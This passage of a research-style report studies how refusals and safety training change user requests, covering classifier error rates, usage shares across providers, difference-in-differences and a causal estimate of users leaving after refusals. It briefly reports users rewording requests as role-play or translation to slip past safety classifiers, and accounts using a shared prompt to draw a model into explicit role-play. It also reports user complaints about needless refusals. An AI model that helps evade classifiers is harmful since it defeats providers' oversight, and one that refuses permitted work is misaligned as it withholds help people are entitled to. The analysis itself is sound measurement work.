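Differences in sensitivity this large do occur. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers with a separate model's judgment of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group requesting an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A user who switched from wording a request as an uncensored novel to wording it as role-play or translation would have been less likely to appear in the count.

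A provider that knows its error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

*true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)*

If the provider uses the new sensitivity of 30%, it correctly estimates a true rate of 50 per 10,000 from the observed 20. If it uses the old 70%, it gets about 21 and would wrongly conclude that training had cut fake-review requests by more than half. The provider therefore has to measure sensitivity again after refusals begin, using hand-checked conversations that include disguised requests.

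False positives matter most when the behavior is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a hypothetical classifier that detected 80% of these messages, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, would flag 0.058% of all messages, and about 86% of those flags would be mistakes. Halving the false-positive rate would then reduce the share of messages flagged by 43%, even if users' behavior stayed the same. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

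Developers also adjust their classifiers. OpenAI has said that the classifier behind its content blocking sometimes underestimated how severe a message was, and that it was tuning the thresholds. A provider can avoid this kind of break by applying one classifier to both old and new conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did. They also compared their classifier's ratings with a human's on 350 ratings from 50 conversations. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. But these rates are averages over the whole period, so they cannot show whether the classifier worked equally well in each month, and using the same classifier throughout does not help if users change their wording.

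### Other reasons for a request to become rarer

A category of requests can shrink sharply even when the model is supposed to help with it. OpenAI's public usage data, OpenAI Signals, covers one million messages a month from adults on ChatGPT's consumer plans. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% of messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. If ChatGPT had begun to refuse coding requests during that time, someone might have attributed the two-thirds drop to the refusals.

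Part of the drop may come from programmers moving from ChatGPT to Codex, OpenAI's new coding agent, which the data exclude. Requests for images and other media within ChatGPT also rose from 2.0% to 8.8% of messages. If these requests were in addition to everything else people asked for, they would have reduced every other category's share by about 7%.

New users are another possible cause. Rijo reports that people with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages at the start of the period and 51.8% at the end. Even if these users had sent no coding requests and everyone else had kept sending them at the same rate, the share of coding would have fallen only from 13.5% to 13.5 × 48.2 / 57.8 = 11.3%. It actually fell to 4.6%. An analyst could make the same check for fake reviews with any trait that the provider records, but several traits may change together. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT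 adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and in more countries, as well as among users with feminine names.

Existing users' habits also change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time. If a seller requests one fake review a week while going from 5 conversations a week to 20, those requests fall from 20% of the seller's conversations to 5%, even though the seller wants as many fake reviews as before. A lower price or a more generous free plan could have the same effect by encouraging people to use the product for more casual questions.

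The choice of sample can also exclude relevant users. OpenAI Signals leaves out users who have deleted their accounts or have not allowed OpenAI to train on their data. People who want fake reviews may be more likely than most to choose that privacy setting, especially after a refusal, and would then be missing from the data even if they kept asking. Revisions to the data can also change a trend. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that the share of messages seeking information rose less in the October 2026 release than in earlier data.

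Account bans can also reduce requests. Using Clio, Anthropic found many accounts that used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and it removed them for coordinated abuse. OpenAI also bans some users over violence. If a company tightens a rule by training its model and banning offenders in the same month, the fall in requests will combine both effects. Excluding the banned accounts from the figures before and after the change would separate the two effects, but it would also leave out what may be the most persistent users.

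Some requests rise and fall with the calendar or the news. OpenAI's data start in July 2024 and end in September 2026. Many countries have school holidays in July and classes in September, so comparing those two months could show a change in tutoring requests that only reflects the school year. Comparing the same month in different years is safer, although it does not help with one-off events. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for election-related misuse, and most of what it removed involved ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material. If Anthropic had trained Claude that October to refuse such work, requests for it would have dropped sharply in November, but they would have dropped anyway because the campaigns were over.

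Refusals can also shorten conversations. Suppose 100 people each spend 10 messages on getting fake reviews written. After the model is trained to refuse, each still asks but leaves after 4 messages. The number of messages about fake reviews falls by 60%, from 1,000 to 400, although all 100 people still want them. A provider that counts messages, as OpenAI Signals does, would see a large fall, while one that counts users or conversations would see none. Labels that depend on repetition can also miss short conversations. In Sharma and colleagues' scheme, a conversation counts as a moderate case only if the user regularly hands over decisions. If Claude declines to make the first decision and the user leaves, the conversation will probably get a lower rating, whatever the user wanted.

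### Dating a change that nobody announced

Even when a company announces an update, it may do so weeks after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update on mental distress went live on October 3, but OpenAI didn't publish its account of the update until October 27.

Misdating an update by 24 days can hide most of its effect. Suppose a similar update on October 3 halves a kind of request overnight, from 40 to 20 per 10,000. An analyst who assumes it began on October 27 compares the 30 days before that date with the 30 days after. The update was already in effect for 24 of the 30 "before" days, so their average is (6 × 40 + 24 × 20) / 30 = 24. The analyst sees a fall from 24 to 20, or 17%, when the real fall was 50%. The wrong date would also distort an interrupted time series, which looks for a break in a trend at a known date. Picking the date with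 the largest fall doesn't solve the problem, because usage always fluctuates and the largest dip will then look like the effect of a policy.

An update can also change more than the provider emphasizes in its announcement. In OpenAI's tests, the October version improved on its predecessor from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health, but also from 0.720 to 0.800 on requests about nonviolent crime, so a researcher could not use those requests as an unaffected comparison. OpenAI had also begun to send sensitive conversations to safer models and to remind people to take breaks during long sessions, so even knowing the correct date of the update would not isolate the effect of the training.

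Outsiders can estimate when some refusals began by repeatedly sending a model the same requests. Dai and colleagues ran their Wikipedia test every two weeks, which narrows down when the unannounced refusals about Israel and abortion began. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between August 18 and September 1, 2025, and GPT-5's rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20% in the September 2 round.

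An apparent change of policy can be due to chance, because a model may refuse a request once and fulfill it the next time. To check the rise in refusals on abortion, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. A page with a 75% chance of refusal avoids refusal in a single test one time in four, but in five tests in a row only about one time in 1,000. Repeating the tests therefore makes the dates much more reliable, but it is expensive. A single round with GPT-5 cost between $150 and $210.

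An audit could send the same set of requests for fake reviews every day, in both open and disguised wording. It would have to detect partial answers as well as refusals. Dai and colleagues did not count responses that quietly replaced or shortened the text, and they had to write a largely new list of refusal phrases when GPT-5 came out. They also tested the models through OpenAI's API, which may behave differently from the ChatGPT app. An audit can date a change only for the model it tests. The rise in refusals about Israel occurred in GPT-4.1 but not in GPT-5, so an analyst looking for its effect on users would need to know which model answered in each conversation.

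## Comparing usage across providers

A provider's records cover only its own product, so finding out where missing requests went requires data from other providers. Companionship and role-play are a good test case because some companies train their models to discourage these uses, while others build products around them. Published figures for their share of usage range from less than 0.1% to more than half. However, these figures measure different things, and several causes besides training could produce the same gap.

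### Three measurements of role-play

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations were "affective", meaning that people came to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need. Most of these people wanted coaching or advice about relationships. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%. Anthropic says the last figure reflects Claude's training to discourage such role-play. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), the sample contained 4,459,238 conversations from April 6 to 18, 2025, so fewer than about 4,500 were romantic or sexual role-play.

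The study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues counts messages instead of conversations. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that games and role-play made up 0.4% of the messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. The data run to July 2025. They cover only consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

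*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure for role-play. It analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that models read and write) that passed through OpenRouter. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| | Claude.ai | ChatGPT | Open-weight models on OpenRouter |
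|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | About 52% |
| Unit | Conversations | Messages | Tokens |
| Label | Romantic or sexual role-play | Games and role-play | Role-playing games, adult content and creative dialogue |
| Population | Adults on Free and Pro plans | Users of consumer plans | Developers and users of their apps |
| Period | April 2025 | Up to July 2025 | May to November 2025 |

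### Why the figures are not comparable

Counting messages instead of conversations can by itself produce most of a gap this large. Suppose a product has 100 conversations. One is a role-play with 40 exchanges (a message and its reply), and the other 99 have four exchanges each. Role-play is then 1% of conversations but 40 / (40 + 99 × 4) ≈ 9% of messages.

Its share of tokens is larger still. A chat app usually sends the model the whole conversation again with each new message, and OpenRouter counts what the model reads as well as what it writes. If every exchange adds 300 tokens, a conversation of *n* exchanges uses

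*300 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 150 · n · (n + 1)*

tokens. That is 3,000 tokens for four exchanges and 246,000 for 40, so role-play makes up 246,000 / (246,000 + 99 × 3,000) = 45% of tokens. The same behavior can thus appear as 1%, 9% or 45%. On OpenRouter, other uses are long as well. Programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 tokens of input, which lowers role-play's share.

Measuring the share of users instead of the share of conversations gives yet another result. In Zou's survey, 28% to 38% of AI users in every age group used AI for companionship. Someone who has 200 conversations a month, one of them for companionship, counts fully toward that figure, even though companionship makes up only 0.5% of their conversations.

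The labels differ as much as the units. Anthropic had categories for romantic and sexual role-play but none for a dungeon adventure, which would count as "other" unless the player was also looking for company. Anthropic's researchers also removed conversations that mainly produced content, such as a finished story. On OpenRouter, nearly 60% of role-play tokens were labeled as role-playing games and 15.4% as adult content. Figures can differ widely even for a single product. OpenAI puts 11% of ChatGPT use in a broad class called "Expressing", which includes personal reflection and play.

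A change in how conversations are categorized can also look like a trend in usage. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes a later Anthropic analysis in which about 6% of a million Claude conversations sought personal advice. That 6% includes decisions about health, careers and money, many of which would not have counted as affective, so comparing it with the earlier 2.9% does not show that affective use doubled.

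Comparisons also depend on how each provider's conversations were sampled and classified. Aubakirova and colleagues relied on labels for about 0.25% of OpenRouter's prompts, from users who had agreed to the analysis in return for a discount. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters. People with private fantasies may be less likely to agree, while people who role-play for hours may want the discount more, so this selection could raise or lower the figure. At Anthropic, human reviewers agreed with Claude's choice of affective category in 84.3% of cases, but they checked only 100 conversations, too few to test a label that applies to fewer than one in 1,000.

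How a study counts failed attempts matters most for judging the effect of training. Anthropic kept a role-play conversation only if the user had sent at least four messages. If Claude discourages a role-play and the user leaves after two messages, the conversation isn't counted as role-play. The label for sexual role-play also requires detailed descriptions of sexual acts, which may never appear if Claude refuses.

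Suppose that 300 of every 100,000 conversations begin with a request for romantic role-play, and that in 220 of them the user leaves before sending a fourth message because Claude discourages the request. The study would count only the other 80 and report 0.08%, although 0.3% of conversations contained an attempt. Training may well have produced the low figure, as Anthropic says, but the figure does not show that few people ask for romantic role-play.

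OpenRouter's data allow a fairer comparison, because one classifier labels requests to every company's models and usage is always measured in tokens. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens, and role-play a very small share. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. A large gap therefore remains even when the unit and labels are the same.

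### What could explain the remaining gap

Training is one possible explanation for differences in usage between providers. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players like open-weight models partly because content filters restrict them less, but they had no access to the text of the conversations and did not ask users for their reasons. Awan and colleagues asked people what frustrated them most about AI chat products, and in 26 of 170 answers they complained of censorship, including needless refusals and blocked creative work. A disproportionate number of these complaints were about ChatGPT and Claude. The complaints show that some users notice restrictions, but not that those users stopped using the product.

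Reputation could have a similar effect before anyone is refused. Anthropic does not design Claude for emotional support, and many people know it as a programming tool. Someone who wants a virtual companion may never think of Claude, so role-play could be rare on Claude even if the model never refused it.

Price alone could lead an enthusiast to choose a cheaper model, because role-play uses so many tokens. In data that Fradkin collected in early 2025, the median price of input was $3 per million tokens for Anthropic's models and $0.25 for models from companies other than Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Processing the 40-exchange role-play above would cost 74 cents at the higher price and 6 cents at the lower one. For a person who role-plays that much every evening, the monthly cost would be about $22 or less than $2. These estimates price all tokens as input and ignore discounts for repeated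 text.

A price change can also alter the mix of tasks people use a company's models for. For most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, programming often made up more than 80% of the tokens at xAI, Grok's developer. In late November 2025, some consumer apps offered xAI's model for free, and role-play's share rose noticeably. The researchers think the offer attracted many people who were not developers. An analyst who saw only the shares might have thought that xAI had trained its model to refuse less.

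Product features also differ. Anthropic studied only text conversations but notes that OpenAI found emotional topics more common in voice conversations, so a product with a popular voice mode may attract more companionship use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how competing hosts sell the same open-weight model with different prices, safety wrappers and conversation length limits. A role-player may prefer one host because of its length limit rather than the model's training.

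Products also attract different people. People who use Claude as their main assistant are 33 years old on average, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. Age probably does not explain the gap, since Zou found no significant relationship between age and companionship use. The apps that connect to OpenRouter are a more likely cause. In one week of April 2025, the programming apps Cline and Roo Code used about 546 billion tokens, and three apps for chatting with invented characters, Shapes Inc, SillyTavern and Chub AI, used about 92 billion. Fradkin warns that these two kinds of app are overrepresented on OpenRouter, so role-play's large share there partly reflects which apps use the marketplace.

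A figure for one product can also miss how people use the same model elsewhere. Romantic and sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations in Anthropic's Claude.ai sample. In the month Anthropic drew that sample, SillyTavern users relied mostly on DeepSeek and Claude, so some people were probably role-playing with Claude through SillyTavern. Anthropic's study did not include those conversations.

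Finally, a snapshot omits everyone who has already left. A product might have 100,000 users, 1,000 of whom come for role-play. If the provider trains its model to discourage role-play and 900 of them move to a competitor, a survey of the product's users a year later would find that 0.1% role-play. The result would be the same if the product had attracted only 100 role-players and lost none, so an analyst cannot tell from the low share whether the training displaced anyone.

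### Role-play's share of a model and a model's share of role-play

The 52% figure is easy to misread as meaning that about half of all role-play goes to open-weight models. It means that about half of what open-weight models do is role-play. The two shares answer different questions, and the model's total traffic connects them:

*model's share of role-play = (model's traffic × role-play's share of that traffic) / all role-play traffic*

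Role-play can be a small share of a product's messages and still be common in absolute terms. Applying ChatGPT's 0.4% share to its 2.5 billion messages a day gives 10 million role-play messages a day. A companion app with one million messages a day, all of them role-play, would have a tenth as many.

In OpenRouter's data, role-play was the largest use of open-weight models, yet proprietary models, which companies offer only through their own services, received about 70% of all role-play tokens in May 2025. Open-weight models from outside China received 22% and Chinese ones 8%. Proprietary models could lead because they handled much more traffic overall.

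By late 2025, the proprietary share of role-play had fallen to 42%, while open-weight models from outside China had reached 43%. The proprietary share could have fallen without any users moving away from restricted models. If proprietary models handled 70 units of role-play in both periods while the total grew from 100 to 167, their share would fall from 70% to 42%. All of that growth could come from new role-players who chose open-weight models from the start. OpenRouter was growing quickly, with daily traffic rising from around 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025, according to Fradkin.

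### Evidence that users switch

Releases of new models give some evidence about switching, because users have another option. Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew traffic from its predecessor, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained users without visibly drawing any from other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025, also gained users without an obvious loss elsewhere, although OpenRouter at first offered only a free version with usage limits. Fradkin interprets the two Gemini releases as expanding the market.

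Fradkin states two assumptions behind that interpretation. One is that no other event of similar size affected demand at the same time, and the other is that the new model did not lead people to join or leave OpenRouter. The second is doubtful because the platform was growing fivefold. Suppose an older model handles 100 requests a day, loses 30 to Gemini, and gains 30 from new customers. Its traffic stays at 100, so the release appears to have taken nothing from it even though some users switched.

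Fradkin also found that users of the same app rely on a mix of models. Among SillyTavern's users, many less popular models together had a substantial share of usage, alongside DeepSeek and Claude. The data do not track individuals, so each person might still use only one model. But an app that offers several models in one menu makes it easy to send a refused request to another model.

Aubakirova and colleagues tracked groups of users who began using a model in the same month. Several groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again, in one case about three months after starting, which suggests that some people tried alternatives and came back. If refused users behave like this, a provider will find more displacement if it counts departures after one month than after six.

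Surveys can ask individuals directly which assistants they use and whether they have switched. Awan and colleagues surveyed 170 active users and found that 82.4% had used at least two assistants within six months and 52.9% had used at least three. Most of those who had changed their main assistant had left ChatGPT, including 11 of the 14 who switched to Claude and five of the six who switched to Grok. Since Grok's users valued its content policy, some of those five may have left because of refusals, but most people start with ChatGPT, which could also explain why most switchers came from it.

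The sample consisted mostly of daily AI users, and three quarters of respondents lived in North America or South Asia. Partway through, the researchers added DeepSeek and Mistral to the list of assistants respondents could select, which might have reminded some of a product they would otherwise have left out. Having used a second assistant once in six months is also a lenient criterion. In Zou's survey, the number of people who gave different tasks to different assistants was only about half the number who had tried a second one.

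Neither survey included a question about what people did after a refusal. Head-to-head votes, in which people compare two models' answers to the same request, do not measure this either, because voters choose an answer without having to leave a product. The evidence shows that many users could take a refused request to another product with little effort, but not how often they do.

### Difference-in-differences

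If the products differ so much, an analyst might ignore their levels and compare how they change. Difference-in-differences does this. It subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group, in the hope that what remains is the effect of the measure. With *A* for attempts at the provider that changed its training, *B* for attempts at a comparison provider, and 0 and 1 for before and after:

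*estimate = (A<sub>1</sub> − A<sub>0</sub>) − (B<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>0</sub>)*

Suppose that provider A trains its model to discourage role-play in August, and that role-play attempts there fall from 100 in July to 60 in September. At provider B, which changed nothing, they fall from 100 to 90 because students have gone back to school. A would have lost 10 attempts anyway, so the estimated effect of the training is −40 − (−10) = −30.

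The method assumes that, without the training, attempts at A would have changed by the same amount as attempts at B. Economists call this parallel trends. It also assumes that the training doesn't affect B.

The parallel-trends assumption is hard to defend for AI products. On OpenRouter, science fell from more than half of the tokens processed by OpenAI's models in early 2025 to less than 15% late in the year. Role-play on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, grew in September and October and shrank in November. Aubakirova and colleagues do not attribute either change to refusals. A researcher who had used one of these providers as a comparison would have subtracted a change unrelated to the provider under study.

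The second assumption fails if users respond to the training by moving to B. Suppose again that A falls from 100 to 60, but that B rises from 100 to 130 because 30 attempts moved there. The estimate is

*(60 − 100) − (130 − 100) = −40 − 30 = −70*

Total attempts fell by only 10, from 200 to 190, but the method gives an estimated reduction of 70. B has become a contaminated control, which is a comparison group that the measure itself changes. Here, the measure changes B because displaced users join it.

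The error grows with displacement. Let *L* be the number of attempts that leave A and *d* the displacement rate. If all displaced attempts go to B and nothing else changes, B gains *d · L*, and so

*estimate = −L − d · L = −L(1 + d)*

*change in total attempts = −L + d · L = −L(1 − d)*

With 40 attempts leaving A, the results are:

| Displacement rate | Estimate | Change in total attempts |
|---|---|---|
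| 0% | −40 | −40 |
| 50% | −60 | −20 |
| 75% | −70 | −10 |
| 100% | −80 | 0 |

The estimate is largest when nobody has stopped making the requests that the training targets. A provider that relied on it would therefore judge training most effective when it had changed people's behavior least.

An analyst cannot detect the mistake from the counts alone. Suppose instead that B rose from 100 to 130 because a television series had made role-play popular, and that nobody moved. Without the training, A would also have reached 130, so −70 would be correct. The same four numbers are consistent with a reduction of 70 or 10, depending on why B grew. The analyst can check whether B's growth began in the week of A's change and came from people who also had accounts at A. If the growth began months earlier, the television series would be the more likely explanation.

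Using shares of role-play instead of counts makes contamination unavoidable. On OpenRouter, the proprietary share fell by 28 percentage points and the share of open-weight models from outside China rose by 21. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −49 points. But the shares add up to 100%, so when one group's share falls, the combined share of the others must rise, even if no user has moved. The −49 therefore does not measure how much role-play there was.

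### Choosing a comparison group

A much larger comparison provider reduces the contamination. If B had 10,000 attempts and gained 30, it would have grown by only 0.3%, and the estimate would be −40% − 0.3% = −40.3%, very close to A's actual loss of 40%. But 30 of the 40 attempts missing from A would have moved to B. A clean comparison group can therefore show how many attempts the training removed from A, but not how many of them stopped altogether.

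Users displaced from A also cannot distort usage of a product that is closed to them, such as an assistant available only to one company's employees. But few people role-play at work, so demand there may follow a different trend. The products whose users most resemble A's give the best estimate of what would have happened at A without the refusals, but they are also where A's users are most likely to go. Researchers face the same problem when they use one search engine, such as Yandex, to judge the effect of a restriction at another.

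Instead of using competitors for comparison, the analyst could use other requests at A, such as requests for recipes, which would reflect changes in A's overall popularity. But a role-player who leaves A may also start asking for recipes elsewhere. If A loses 40 role-play attempts and 5 of 100 recipe requests for that reason, the estimate is −35 instead of −40. The analyst would also have to check that the training did not change the answers to recipe requests.

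A better comparison is a random group of A's own users who keep the old model for a while. They resemble A's other users except that their model lacks the new training, and they have no new reason to leave. Word of the refusals might still reach them and discourage them from asking. This comparison gives a good estimate of what happened at A, but to find out whether the missing attempts stopped or moved elsewhere, A would also have to learn what both groups did outside its service.

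The analyst has to count A and its competitors together and compare whole markets to measure the change in total attempts. Suppose that A introduces the training in one country but not in a similar neighboring one. Attempts across all products fall from 200 to 190 in the first country and stay at 200 in the second. The estimate of −10 is correct because attempts that move from A to B remain in the first country's total, and the second country's total is unaffected unless people in the first pretend to be there to get the old model.

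This requires comparable counts from every product that displaced users might choose, or records of what a sample of people do across all of them. Open-weight models make that difficult because people can run them on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that OpenRouter's data don't include such use. If five of the ten missing attempts had moved to a model on someone's laptop, the providers' combined records would show ten fewer attempts even though only five had stopped.

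## Refusals that occur by chance in conversation logs

Models sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev developed a method called RAW, short for "refusal aversion in the wild", that uses these chance differences to estimate how a refusal changes a user's next step. A provider could make a similar comparison by letting a random group of users keep the old model, but those users would go on receiving harmful help, and outsiders can't run such an experiment.

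### Why the same request gets different responses

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the system then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the system always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws each token with the probability the model computed. If a reply is about as likely to begin with "Sorry" as with "Sure", whether the user gets a refusal can depend on the draw.

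Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, repeatedly sent 876 harmful requests to four small models and recorded whether each response was a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one kind of response in five tries. Most of the others were refused every time. Chance mattered most where the line between harmful and harmless was unclear. In a test with 20 tries per request, fewer than 16 of the responses were of the same kind for 89% of requests related to copyright, 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

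Newer models can also refuse a prompt in some runs and answer it in others. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs of the same prompt and gave a score in the other 14.

In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) call each such interaction a "micro experiment", because the person received one response but could by chance have received another. An average over thousands of micro experiments can reveal an effect, but a single one is of little use because nobody can observe what that person would have done after the other response.

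### Comparing like with like

RAW treats each conversation as one observation. A language model labels the opening reply as a refusal or not, with a second classifier as a backup. The two agreed on 89% of the replies they both labeled.

The method then represents what the user's opening request is about with an embedding, and how risky it is with a score from OpenAI's moderation tool. The embedding here is a list of 1,024 numbers, and similar requests have similar lists. Kireyev keeps only requests whose risk score is above 0.01, because refusals are rare among the rest. Even across all requests, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found refusals in only about 2.5% of sampled replies in one of the two collections Kireyev used and fewer than 1% in the other.

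The outcome is whether the user sends another message in the same conversation. Any message counts, including an empty one or a question about something else. The effect to estimate is

*effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]*

where *T* = 1 means that the model refused, *Y*(1) is 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 otherwise, *Y*(0) is the same for an answer, and *E* stands for the average. In words, it is the share of refused conversations that continued, minus the share of those same conversations that would have continued if the model had answered.

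The answered conversations have to supply the second share, and they often contain different requests. Suppose a log contains two opening requests, each in 100 conversations:

| Opening request | Refused | Continued after refusal | Answered | Continued after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harsh review of a rival's blender | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Fifty fake five-star reviews | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
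| Both | 100 | 14 (14%) | 100 | 36 (36%) |

Overall, 14% of users continued after a refusal and 36% after an answer, a gap of 22 points. Within each request, the gap is only 10 points. The other 12 points arise because the model mostly refuses the second request, and the people who make it tend to leave early even when they get an answer.

Matching removes this distortion by pairing each refused conversation with an answered one that began almost identically. If they had received answers, 8 of the 20 refused users who made the first request (40%) and 16 of the 80 who made the second (20%) would have continued. That is 24 of the 100 users, and 14 actually continued, so the matched estimate is −10 percentage points.

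In one of Kireyev's real pairs, two conversations opened with the same request for a slightly violent gangster's speech. The user left after the open-weight model Vicuna-13b refused in one conversation, but continued after it answered in the other. Such close matches are scarce. Vicuna-13b refused 537 risky requests, but strict matching on both the embedding and the score produced only 61 pairs.

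### The doubly robust estimate

Kireyev's main estimate uses every conversation in the risky group. It relies on two predictions that a machine-learning program makes from the embedding and the risk score. One, *m*, is the chance that the user would continue after an answer. The other, *e*, is the chance that the model refuses. The program makes each prediction without having seen that conversation during fitting. With *n<sub>R</sub>* for the number of refused conversations and *Y* = 1 if the user continued, the estimate is

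*effect = (1 / n<sub>R</sub>) · [Σ<sub>refused</sub> (Y − m) − Σ<sub>answered</sub> (e / (1 − e)) · (Y − m)]*

The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with what *m* predicts they would have done after an answer. The second sum corrects for errors in *m*, using data from users who got an answer. It gives the most weight to answered requests of the kind that the model usually refuses.

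In the blender example, suppose *e* is correct, at 20% and 80%, but *m* is wrong and predicts 30% for both requests. Of the 100 refused users, 14 continued and *m* predicts 30, so the first sum is 14 − 30 = −16. Among users who got an answer, 32 continued after the first request, where *m* predicts 24, and 4 after the second, where *m* predicts 6. The weights are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the second sum is 0.25 × 8 + 4 × (−2) = −6. The estimate is (−16 + 6) / 100, or −10 points, which is correct even though *m* is wrong.

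If *m* is correct instead, at 40% and 20%, the second sum is zero for any weights, and the first is 14 − 24 = −10. Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because only one of the two predictions has to be right.

Both can be wrong in practice. Ten of Kireyev's conversations open with the same request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotizes another to act like a dog. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and answered once. The program estimated a 50% chance of refusal for the answered conversation, which gave it a weight of about 1. An estimate of 90% would have given it a weight of 9.

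Athey and colleagues propose measuring such chances directly by running the model again on the logged request. Suppose an analyst repeats the cartoon request until the model answers it five times, and this takes 50 runs. Then 50 / 5 = 10 is an unbiased estimate of 1 / (1 − *e*), and subtracting 1 gives the weight of 9. The analyst doesn't have to compare texts. However, the analyst needs the model version and settings the user had, and providers have withdrawn some old versions.

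### Checking for hidden causes

RAW assumes that, among requests with the same embedding and risk score, nothing that affects the chance of refusal also affects whether the user continues. A trick phrase that the embedding fails to capture could violate this assumption, because the model might refuse when it detects the phrase, and the people who use such phrases might be unusually persistent.

Kireyev therefore calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn each result. Γ is the factor by which this cause could multiply the odds of refusal within a matched pair. At Γ = 1, both conversations in a pair are equally likely to be the refused one, while at Γ = 3, one of them could have a 75% chance. Six of the 13 most precise results remain statistically significant up to Γ = 3. The highest such threshold was 6.34, for the original GPT-4. Kireyev regards a result as only suggestive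 if a Γ below 1.5 is enough to overturn it.

The date of a conversation could also be a hidden cause. Between November 2023 and March 2024, the share of risky requests that GPT-4 Turbo refused rose from 8.4% to 25.4%. All the conversations used the same version of the model, so users had probably begun to ask for different things. Adding the date to the predictions changed the estimate by only about 0.1 points, because the embedding and risk score already captured most of that shift.

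### What happened after refusals by 15 models

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research demonstration site where people tried out different models between April and August 2023. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025, and it provides two datasets, a general sample and a larger sample of risky conversations. Some models appear in more than one dataset, which makes 19 combinations of model and dataset.

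Thirteen combinations had enough refusals and precise enough estimates to use. The table gives the change in the share of users who continued, in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval:

| Model | Conversations | Effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
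| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
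| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the first seven rows, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 2.9 to 17.4 points. For the original GPT-4, about 17 of every 100 refused conversations ended at the refusal but would have continued after an answer. The other six rows show no significant effect. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny loss, whereas the interval for GPT-4o mini's risky conversations includes a loss of 11 points. The smaller effects depend on how the classifier labels refusals. When Kireyev used only the second classifier, the losses for the three GPT-4 versions remained significant, but Vicuna-13b's shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

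A simple comparison would often have been misleading. For Koala-13b, the share of users who continued was 21 percentage points lower after refusals than after other replies. After adjustment, the gap was 3 points and no longer significant. As in the blender example, Koala mostly refused requests from people who tended to leave early anyway.

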